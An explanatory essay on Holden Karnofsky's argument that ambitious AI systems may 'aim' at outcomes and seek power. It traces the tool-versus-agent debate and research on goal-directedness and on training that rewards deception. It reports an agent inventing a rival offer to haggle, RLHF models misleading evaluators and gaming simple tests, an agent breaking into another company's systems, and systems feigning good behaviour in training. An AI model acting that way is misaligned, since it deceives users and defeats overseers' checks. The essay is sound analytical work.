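# Holden Karnofsky's "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?" and the claim that AI systems have no goals

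## The claim that AI has no goals, and the essay that answers it

A standard objection to warnings that AI systems could one day take control of the world from people is that AI systems have no goals, and so would have no reason to take control. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped to lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a widely used answer, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes on 29 November 2022. He argues that AI systems trained to accomplish ambitious things will probably work toward particular outcomes, that these may not be the outcomes their developers wanted, and that power over people would help to bring about nearly any of them. A decade earlier, he had himself argued at length for a version of the no-goals objection, against the people who were then warning about AI.

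### Three things the objection can mean

The claim is often about psychology. AI systems have no desires or feelings, the argument goes, so nothing would move them to turn on anyone. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributes the fear of an AI uprising to a habit of crediting machines with human emotions and drives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes a similar view of stories in which AI develops a will to survive. On this view, the stories reveal more about the people telling them than about language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

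The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a more careful version of the claim in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people impose those purposes, whereas living things have purposes of their own. His view is compatible with Karnofsky's worry, because a system can pursue an imposed purpose by harmful means.

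Others mean that AI is only software computing outputs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in April 2026 that anyone who looks under the hood finds "software running on top of computers" and not an alien, according to a transcript that Shimabukuro (2026) prepared with ChatGPT's help. In the New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) asked why experts discuss computer programs as if they had souls, and traced the panic about out-of-control AI to misleading language that starts with researchers. Weatherby accepted that the behaviour behind the panic is real, writing that the models keep doing things that might otherwise count as crimes. In one case, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. The National's editorial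 *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) called this an example of systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to.

AI systems are software, and Karnofsky does not dispute this. But a chess program is also software, and it chooses its moves based on where they lead.

The remaining version of the claim is about how people will use AI, whatever AI is like inside. On this view, developers will build systems that work out answers or plans and display them, and people will decide what to do and act. Karnofsky, who wrote the fullest statement of the view, called such a system a "tool" and used "agent" for a system that carries out the actions it selects.

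### The Google Maps argument

Karnofsky worked the idea out in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in a phone call and a run of emails that survive as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). They were discussing the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) whose staff wanted to make sure that a future superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky doubted that such an AI needed goals at all. In an email of 18 May 2011 he sketched, in a few lines of code, a program that would be extremely capable and would never do anything:

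1. The program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. It goes through every possible action and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores each predicted outcome and keeps the action with the highest score so far.
4. When the list runs out, it reports the winning action to the user, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

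Replacing "report" with "execute" in the last step turns the program into an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step was beyond what people and computers could already do.

Tallinn replied that it was the prediction step that worried him. He also pointed out that the design's safety would be easy to undo. Someone could write a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere, that repeatedly queries the adviser about which data to send over the internet next. Karnofsky agreed that this extension was probably easy and that the adviser would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he saw the danger as coming from the user, and research on giving AI the right goals would do little about a greedy or malicious owner.

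In the emails, Karnofsky accepted that a computer could learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because programmers can simulate a chessboard perfectly. He found it hard to imagine the same method producing general intelligence, which seemed to require a perfect simulation of the entire world. He expected people to understand intelligence first and then write the algorithm themselves.

Karnofsky (2012) took the argument to the web forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, as one of several objections to the institute. A reader reposted that part of the text as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The argument's central example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route changes the settings and gets another. Karnofsky wrote that the software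 has no overarching "want", so it has no reason to trick anybody. It may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he considered that an error, not manipulation.

Karnofsky argued that tool mode should be the default picture of how advanced AI will work, not just a possibility. Practically all existing software could run that way, he argued. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. He also thought, though without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. A programmer who can separate those steps in the code can leave out the step that carries out an action.

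Karnofsky also considered the reply that rival developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He answered that such a developer would be defying conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security against reckless people. This part of the 2012 case has held up worst, because it treats building agents as a reckless exception. By 2026, agents were common enough that Nvidia released a product to keep them within the authority their users give them (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*).

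### Yudkowsky's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser counted the tool argument among the complaints that he considered incorrect but that the institute had never clearly argued against in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, wrote a reply within months.

He mainly objected to the harmless-looking word "report". Suppose a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user asks why, but the true explanation is a calculation that no human can check, so the designers require the plan to be understandable. The program now has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Karnofsky wanted the program to optimize only the plan, but it now also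 selects for effects on the user's mind.

What goes wrong then depends on how the program scores explanations. If it scores them by how accurate the user's beliefs become, it can favour a true statement with terrible effects. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program truthfully reports that death is near and certain, predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide, and records a cure at no cost. If the program instead scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it can favour a falsehood that leads the user to the right action. Yudkowsky did not present any one of these failures as certain. He argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification, and that writing the specification takes the same skills as designing a safe agent.

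Yudkowsky's second, more practical objection was to Karnofsky's claim that software normally advises. He answered that most software acts without asking for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up requesting permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook this because the software they notice is the kind that interacts with them. Human approval takes time, so designers include it only where it is worth the delay.

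In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and he allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern later described more ways a question-answering system could go wrong in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its responses might steer users toward easy questions, or it might simplify or control the world to make it easier to predict. All of these failures can occur only if the system optimises its answers for some effect on the world. Google Maps does not do this, and an advanced adviser might not either. The exchange showed that a tool's safety depends on its internal workings, which nobody could specify in 2012.

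### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (6 September 2016), Karnofsky announced that he now took the risk seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and the one he ranked first has little to do with tools or agents. In 2012 he had noticed that hardly any AI experts endorsed the institute's warnings, and he inferred that they must have strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. The tool-agent distinction was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

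The guess was wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met people who worked on machine learning and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topic and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute, Karnofsky expected experts to ignore or pan it. But at least one prominent AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher answer the book with anything like the tool argument.

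This is a reason to stop deferring to an imagined consensus, but only a weak reason to think the tool argument wrong, since an argument can be sound even if no expert uses it. Karnofsky also gave a technical reason that bears directly on the objection. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. He now thought that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build with reinforcement learning than an effective tool. Both methods also make it extremely hard to see how a finished system reaches its results. The 2012 argument depended on a programmer being able to find the line marked "execute" and replace it, but a trained network may have no such line. Karnofsky did not rule out the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would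 prove infeasible.

### The 2022 essay and its assumptions

Karnofsky wrote the Cold Takes essay for lay readers and claimed no originality for it. He named as its most direct inspiration a 2022 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. He also drew on a 2021 report by another colleague, Joe Carlsmith, who had broken the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI into six premises. (A footnote discloses that Karnofsky's wife co-founded the AI company Anthropic and is its president.)

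Karnofsky's main claim is that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely by default, meaning that its chance is more than 50%. By disaster he means AI systems defeating humanity by gaining control of the world, so that they, not people, determine what happens in it, whether or not they kill anyone. The figure applies only under five assumptions, so it is not his estimate of the actual chance of disaster.

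Karnofsky assumes that very powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise like today's. His benchmark is AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He thought this more likely than not this century, with a better than 10% chance within about 15 years. Estimates of the risk ran from about 1% to about 99%, and he hoped to make more progress by asking where AI development was currently heading than by guessing the final outcome.

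Karnofsky also assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures. He did so to show clearly what would happen by default, and planned to relax the assumption in later essays. Taken literally, it is false in 2026. The Nvidia product that Hong describes blocks agents from files and networks they have no permission to use, and monitors them from outside. The "more than 50%" figure therefore does not apply today. It is more useful as a baseline that describes what countermeasures have to prevent.

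Of Karnofsky's assumptions, the one about ambition best answers the no-goals objection. He supposes that people keep pushing AI systems to be more autonomous, creative and effective in unfamiliar situations, and that they succeed. For example, one team might use AI to plan, staff and market a wildly successful snack company, and a competitor might then push its own systems to build a more aggressive one with more addictive snacks. He argues that this pressure favours systems that figure out whatever it takes to reach a result over systems that repeat a fixed procedure.

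That leaves the method. Karnofsky assumes that developers will build these systems by "black-box trial-and-error", the route to general intelligence that he had found hard to imagine in 2011. In his deliberately simplified account it goes like this:

1. Developers give the system a task.
2. The system produces an attempt, at first a more or less random one.
3. A score comes back for the attempt, or information about what would have done better. For fuzzy tasks, such as producing useful scientific insights, human judges may supply the rating.
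4. An automatic adjustment makes behaviour that scored well more likely and behaviour that scored badly less likely.
5. After enough rounds the system is good at the task, and nobody really knows how or why.

People design the learning machinery and choose what to reward, but they do not write the resulting behaviour and mostly cannot work it out by inspecting the finished network. The National's phrase about systems behaving exactly as designed is therefore misleading. It fits Google Maps, where a programmer chose the rule for scoring routes. In a trained system, the scoring rule is part of the training process, and knowing it does not settle what the system computes afterwards. Karnofsky also makes a strong assumption, that the system will do whatever it takes to perform as well as possible in training, including human-like reasoning about the psychology of its judges.

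Karnofsky never takes up the "tool" objection under that name, which is a little surprising given his history with it. Readers have to assemble his answer from different parts of the essay. He answers those who say that AI has no desires by defining "aim" in a way that does not require them. He also notes in the appendix that his argument does not depend on consciousness, and he points out that poker programs already mislead people systematically. The same definition answers the objection that AI is "only software", since his model example of a system with an aim is the chess computer Deep Blue.

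His answer to the version he once held, that AI will advise and people will act, is less developed. It consists of the ambition assumption and an appendix entry on whether the world could avoid ever building dangerous systems. Karnofsky is very skeptical that everyone would hold back indefinitely, and he quotes Cotra on how large the humanitarian, economic and military benefits could be. But the tool proposal was supposed to deliver most of those benefits without an agent, not to forgo them. Karnofsky assumes, without arguing for it, that people will want more than a powerful adviser could provide.

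## What it means for an AI to have an aim

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky uses "aim" in a narrow sense, in which a system has an aim when it makes "calculations, choices and plans selected to reach a particular sort of state". He chose the word because it sounds less human than "goal" or "motivation", though he thinks people who use those words about AI usually mean the same thing.

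### Deep Blue and the television

His simplest example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. At each turn, the program calculates what might follow from each available move and how the move could fit into a longer plan. The more likely a plan is to end with Deep Blue checkmating its opponent, the more likely Deep Blue is to make the moves in that plan. When Karnofsky says that Deep Blue aims for checkmate, he means only that it chooses moves in this way.

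He then imagines an assistant that can use a web browser as a person would and has limited permission to pay from its user's bank account. The user types "Please buy me a great TV for a great price." The assistant plans a series of moves, each of which is a browser command. Deep Blue can only move chess pieces, but a browser offers a huge range of moves. The assistant could email strangers, chat with shops, make phone calls, or write and run code, including code that exploits a security hole.

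Suppose a seller wants $900. The assistant predicts that a polite request will bring the price down to $880, and that a made-up offer from a rival shop will bring it down to $780. If it ranks messages only by their predicted results, it will send the lie. It needs no ill will toward the seller, just as Deep Blue needs none toward a bishop to capture it. The example supports only the claim that ordinary planning can produce deception without malice. Karnofsky does not claim at this point that such lying is likely, and he expects companies to notice deceptive emails about televisions and try to stop them.

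Karnofsky adds that it might be more correct to describe the assistant as aiming for a high satisfaction score from its user. As long as the user can tell a good television from a bad one, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ if the user would be delighted by a mediocre set with an inflated list price and a huge advertised discount. An assistant aiming for the score would buy that set, while one aiming for a great TV would not. The user's request is therefore only weak evidence of what the system is aiming for.

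### Why a utility function proves little

People often describe goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. But anyone can fit a utility function to any behaviour. If whatever a system did gets a 1 and everything else gets a 0, the system is a perfect maximiser. By this method, even a rock lying still maximises a utility function. Karnofsky remarked in 2012, in the passage on Google Maps that Gwern quotes, that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions.

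To say that an AI system has an aim is to say that it chose its actions because of where it calculated they would lead. One way to test this is to block the usual route to the outcome and see whether the system finds another. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a stricter mathematical definition. They ask whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many "sparse" reward functions, which reward only a few states. Using sparse functions makes it harder to count any behaviour as goal-directed by picking a function that rewards each thing the system happened to do. They tested the definition only in toy environments.

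Yudkowsky and others have argued that theorems about expected utility show that sufficiently intelligent systems must be maximisers of some kind. Karnofsky writes in a note that he senses something important in this idea, but no concise version has convinced him. His own argument does not use it.

### From a thermostat to a day-long agent

A basic thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. It holds the temperature steady even if someone opens a window, but it predicts nothing and compares no plans, so it has no aim in Karnofsky's sense. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines improving the thermostat gradually. It gets a better algorithm, then control of the windows, and eventually it upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. The thermostat acquires an aim at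 some point in this progression, but Karnofsky's definition gives no threshold for when that happens.

Google Maps is a harder case than it looks because, like Deep Blue, it compares options by their outcomes, but it does not choose what to display for the effect on the driver. Gwern notes that drivers who follow its directions can make an area's traffic much worse. Even so, Google Maps would be aiming at a traffic pattern only if it picked its directions in order to produce one.

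In 2012 Karnofsky listed a chess program, Rybka, alongside Google Maps as software that works as a tool. Ten years later he also used a chess program as his example of a system with an aim. These statements are compatible because whether a system is an agent depends on who carries out the chosen action, while whether it has an aim depends on how it chose that action. Deep Blue, for example, needed a person to move its pieces. So a tool can have an aim, and having people carry out an AI adviser's plans does not determine what aim those plans serve.

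The definition is vaguest for a chatbot answering one question. It might be trying to reach a state in which the user holds a true belief, or one in which the user approves of the answer, or it might just be producing likely text without trying to reach any state. An observer can learn almost nothing about this from a single answer, because the system meets no obstacle that it has to get around. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which language models did not steer conversations toward any outcome, even over several turns.

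The clearest case of an AI with an aim is an agent that works for a day, since its steps make sense only as parts of a plan and it has to recover from many setbacks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The runs can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that fall into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovers. So even for a long-running agent, the aim of making a profit describes a capable model's behavior well in most runs but poorly in a meltdown.

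### "It has no feelings" and "it is only software"

The lie about the rival shop did not depend on desires, and those who say that AI has none may well be right. Sarah Constantin has a more interesting version of this doubt in *Rethinking AI*. She thinks that humans and other mammals have something special, "agency" or "goal-seeking", which may include awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI would need it before it could robustly pursue self-protection or resources. She wrote this as an update to an April 2023 post, and she did not think any model at the time had such agency.

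Constantin admits that she does not fully understand what this missing thing is, which makes her claim hard to test. A planner can predict, without any inner experience, that being switched off would stop it from buying a television. The important word in her claim is "robustly", because a system might make such a plan once and then stop following it. Researchers can measure how consistently a system follows such plans. In the same update, she dropped her broader scepticism and wrote that the industry would eventually build minds as intelligent as ours.

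Huang's answer to people who see more than software in AI was to look inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through text mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

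They then trained small "probe" programs to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's own position and the location of the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly matched what the probes found. This comes close to meeting Karnofsky's definition, although the network learned its steps in training and nobody wrote them.

But the model was also easy to distract. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The behaviour alone does not show whether the model was somewhat drawn to keys in their own right or was following a habit that usually helps.

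### Whether people will build agents

Karnofsky once held the tool view, a prediction that AI will advise and people will act. Gwern's case against it is partly economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes just a misclick.

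Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering, so with enough training it should never do worse. This last argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the harm an agent could cause by doing things nobody wanted. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

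By 2022 Karnofsky doubted that the whole world would refrain indefinitely from building dangerous systems, but he could imagine substantial caution and delay if enough people agreed about the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that cautious developers could build instead. It would combine a model that generates theories to explain data with a program that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Developers would train it to get the probabilities right, not to achieve anything in the world. It could also make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it cannot favour self-fulfilling predictions. This is a serious attempt to write the specification that Yudkowsky thought was missing from "just make suggestions".

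Gwern and Bengio and colleagues disagree about whether good science requires agency. Gwern thinks agents gain their advantage by choosing what to investigate, while Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers can derive good experiments from probabilities alone. Their paper is a research plan, so it cannot settle the question. They concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results, which is nearly the trick Tallinn described in 2011. They also agree with Gwern that competition favours agents, and conclude that global coordination is needed. They suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how harmful an agent's next action would be and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

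In 2023 a LessWrong user asked, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One reply credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another commenter brought up a 2017 scenario in which it is hard to get an AI simply to fill a cauldron, because a machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron might flood the room. The commenter expected that a robot running on a language model would just fill the cauldron and stop if asked, and thought this should make people reconsider the older arguments, though worries about deception and power-seeking remained.

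Gwern's prediction has since largely come true, at least for what companies sell, and Karnofsky's imaginary assistant became a product in about four years. In September OpenAI launched Dots, a consumer agent that works with Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and in December OpenAI opened Dots to more subscribers, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, is even closer to the television example. It phones insurers to haggle and searches the internet for discounts, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (财联社, 2026). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

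### How stable are the aims?

An agent that buys things may still not pursue anything very consistently. Grace argues that "goal-directed" covers several different properties. A utility maximiser takes every effective opportunity to bring about its outcome, while a "pseudo-agent" pushes toward an outcome in many situations but misses some of these opportunities. Perfect maximising is computationally infeasible, so every real agent, including a person, is a pseudo-agent. As an example of weak goal-directedness, she imagines a system made of a vast number of "if X, then Y" reflexes that reliably tidies a house but never searches for new ways to do it.

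Companies' reasons for wanting goal-directed systems may not extend to the dangerous kind. Grace pictures an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it does not build nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains. If maximisers tend to do things their users never wanted, customers have a reason to buy something milder, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. The milder system would still have an aim in Karnofsky's sense, since his definition requires planning toward a state but does not require using every available means. He relies on his ambition assumption to get from mild aims to dangerous ones.

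Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities for a task they have been given. Their score compares a model's actual result with that of random choices and with what the model could achieve at full effort:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full effort − random)

One study ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks available. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure them as often as it liked with a noisy tool. The study estimated how tall a tower the model would build with full effort by testing each skill separately. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full effort would give 18 cm and the model reaches 17 cm, it scores two thirds.

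Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Adding "really go for it" to one model's instructions helped but did not close the gap. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now well out of date. A low score can also come from a competing aim, since a model that training has pushed toward short answers may skip steps to keep its answer short.

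Newer models keep to an assigned goal better than older ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, then exposed them to news and messages in favour of cutting emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the seven newer systems essentially did not. But some of the newer systems continued the drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. For many of these models, the aim therefore depends heavily on the text in their context. This limits how long they could pursue a harmful plan, though Menon and colleagues point out that better resistance to drift would remove the limit.

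*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Karnofsky. It examines whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. When a model answers the same question 30 times, its error is bias if it always picks the same wrong option and variance if its wrong answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

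However, the measure covers only errors. An agent that reaches its target 95 times in 100 and fails the other five times in unrelated ways would score as highly incoherent, even though it usually gets what it aims for. Averaging many attempts also reduced the incoherence, as the theory predicts, but an agent acting in the real world can rarely undo a step and try again. More importantly for Karnofsky's argument, Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded more or less what people wanted. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

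## How training could produce deception and unintended aims

Karnofsky expects training to reward the wrong thing because the people judging an AI system's answers make mistakes. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* illustrates this with a claim he once made on his blog, that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad. Suppose he was mistaken, and is now training an AI system by rating its answers. The system tells him that pre-agricultural societies had excellent gender equality and gives strong evidence. Karnofsky feels defensive and marks the answer as bad. When the system tries the opposite answer, he marks it as good. He has unintentionally encouraged the system to give a false answer that fits his prejudice instead of an honest one.

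### Honesty against pleasing the judge

Karnofsky worries less about any single mistaken rating than about the general rule a system might learn from many ratings. Developers want it to learn "answer honestly, accurately and helpfully", but it could instead learn "work out what the judge will believe, and say that". Both rules produce true answers when the judge is right, so they earn the same ratings. When the judge is wrong, only the second rule earns a good rating.

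This example uses invented figures, since Karnofsky gives none. A system answers 1,000 questions and gets +1 for each answer the judge marks as good and −1 for each marked as bad. The judge is wrong about 50 questions. A system that always tells the truth scores 950 − 50 = 900, while one that always says what the judge believes scores 1,000.

One objection is that training should produce honesty, because honesty still gets most of the points and looks like a much simpler rule than the alternatives. Karnofsky replies that honesty is less simple than it looks when questions are open-ended and involve value judgments. Developers really want something closer to "behave as people would want if they understood everything you can see", which could easily be more complex than "do whatever gets rewarded". He also thinks that a capable enough system would learn even a complex rule if it earned extra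 points, much as employees learn how their boss judges them. This second reply depends on his assumption that a system will learn whatever rule scores best.

### Why audits may not help

Karnofsky considers having a panel of other people scrutinise one answer in every 100. In the invented example, suppose the panel is always right and the system cannot tell which questions the panel will mark. The panel marks 10 of the 1,000 questions, and the judge is wrong about only 0.5 of those 10 on average. The expected score rises from 900 to 901 for honesty and falls from 1,000 to 999 for pleasing the judge.

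A heavier penalty could close the gap. Say the panel marks a fraction *a* of the questions, and a deception that it catches costs *c* points. On a question that the judge has wrong, pleasing the judge earns 2 points more than honesty if the judge does the marking, and 1 + *c* points less if the panel does. The two rules break even when

2(1 − *a*) = *a*(1 + *c*), which gives *c* = 2/*a* − 3.

The penalty for a caught deception has to be 197 points if the panel marks one question in a hundred, but only 17 if it marks one in ten. The penalty doesn't depend on how many questions the judge has wrong, so a more careful judge narrows the gap, but closing it still takes the same penalty.

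Audits can therefore work in theory, but the panel would have to tell deception from honest error, because a 197-point penalty for every wrong answer would punish both equally. Karnofsky objects that auditing trains the system to give answers that seem good to the panel, and still rewards any deception the panel misses. Real panels also make mistakes, and when the panel makes the same mistake as the judge, the audit penalises the honest answer again.

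### Models that became more persuasive when wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to imitate people's ratings, so that a person doesn't have to rate every answer. They then reward the main model for answers that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

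One of their models read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two imitations of human judgment, one based on ratings of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. Another model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model when its programs passed the two easiest tests available. They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

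Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by about 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. People also approved wrong outputs more often:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
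| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests people tended to write. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program it wrote before training.

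In the most informative comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from the flawed reward, as Karnofsky's argument predicts, and not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

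The study does not show that the models had a plan to deceive anyone. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on these models. Perhaps they had learned a persuasive style without keeping track of which answers were false. In Karnofsky's early example of deception, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot could similarly have found that position by trial and error, without any model of the person watching. Both cases are deception in Karnofsky's sense if the AI systematically chooses actions that mislead people, but neither shows the sophisticated reasoning about judges that he expects from more advanced systems.

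### Why good behaviour does not reveal the aim

A system that learns to please its judges might be doing so to achieve something else. Karnofsky argues that almost any ambitious aim could lead a sufficiently capable system to behave well in training. The system might be aiming for power, for paperclips or for "digital representations of human approval", such as the rating recorded each time it does well. In each case its best strategy, at least at first, is to work out what will make it look useful and safe, and do that. A system that really wants to help would behave in much the same way, so developers cannot tell from the ratings which aim a system has.

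The argument has exceptions. Karnofsky notes that it fails for a system that seeks power only for itself but regards the version running ten minutes from now as a different system, because such a system would gain nothing by waiting.

Karnofsky compares training to human evolution, in which selection for one thing produced aims for another. Natural selection "rewarded" people for having surviving children, but people ended up aiming for status, power and pleasure, and they use birth control to get pleasure without having children. Similarly, developers might reward a system for producing valuable technologies and get one that aims for something else that coincided with this during training.

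Karnofsky concedes in a note that this analogy with evolution "has a lot of problems", since AI developers have many tools that natural selection lacked. They can put a system in unfamiliar situations, see what it does and change its training, whereas natural selection could not test early humans with contraceptives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, objects that their case for alien AI preferences relies on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. Karnofsky relies on the analogy less, because his argument about fallible judges does not need it. Evolution is one example of selection producing aims that differ from what was selected for, and one example cannot establish how often training will do the same.

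### Where training starts

A commenter on the essay raised the more basic objection that mistakes in the ratings are not enough to produce deception, because the result also depends on what the system is inclined to do before the ratings reshape it. Even if training could find a deceptive strategy, it might not settle on it if the strategy is unlikely to begin with and the extra reward is small. In the invented example, pleasing the judge brings a higher reward on only 5% of questions.

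The reader illustrated this with a self-driving taxi trained on passengers' star ratings. Long before the taxi is able to deceive anyone, it could get good ratings in many ways that its makers do not want, such as breaking traffic laws to arrive sooner. If training simply produced the most common kind of behaviour among all those that score well, the taxi would be very bad. A sensible company would first build a safe car and then adjust it, within limits, to please passengers. By the time its cars could deceive people, the company would already have chosen a starting point that favoured good behaviour. The reader added that AI systems learn behaviours, not goals, and that language models start from an approximation of what people write.

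Another commenter replied that these points show only that nobody knows what the starting point is like, not that it is benign. The commenter also thought it would be surprising if training could not find a higher-scoring strategy. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the objection proves AI safe. But the same uncertainty weakens Karnofsky's claim that disaster is more than 50% likely under his assumptions. He needs a reason to think training will usually find the bad strategies, and he mostly assumes it will.

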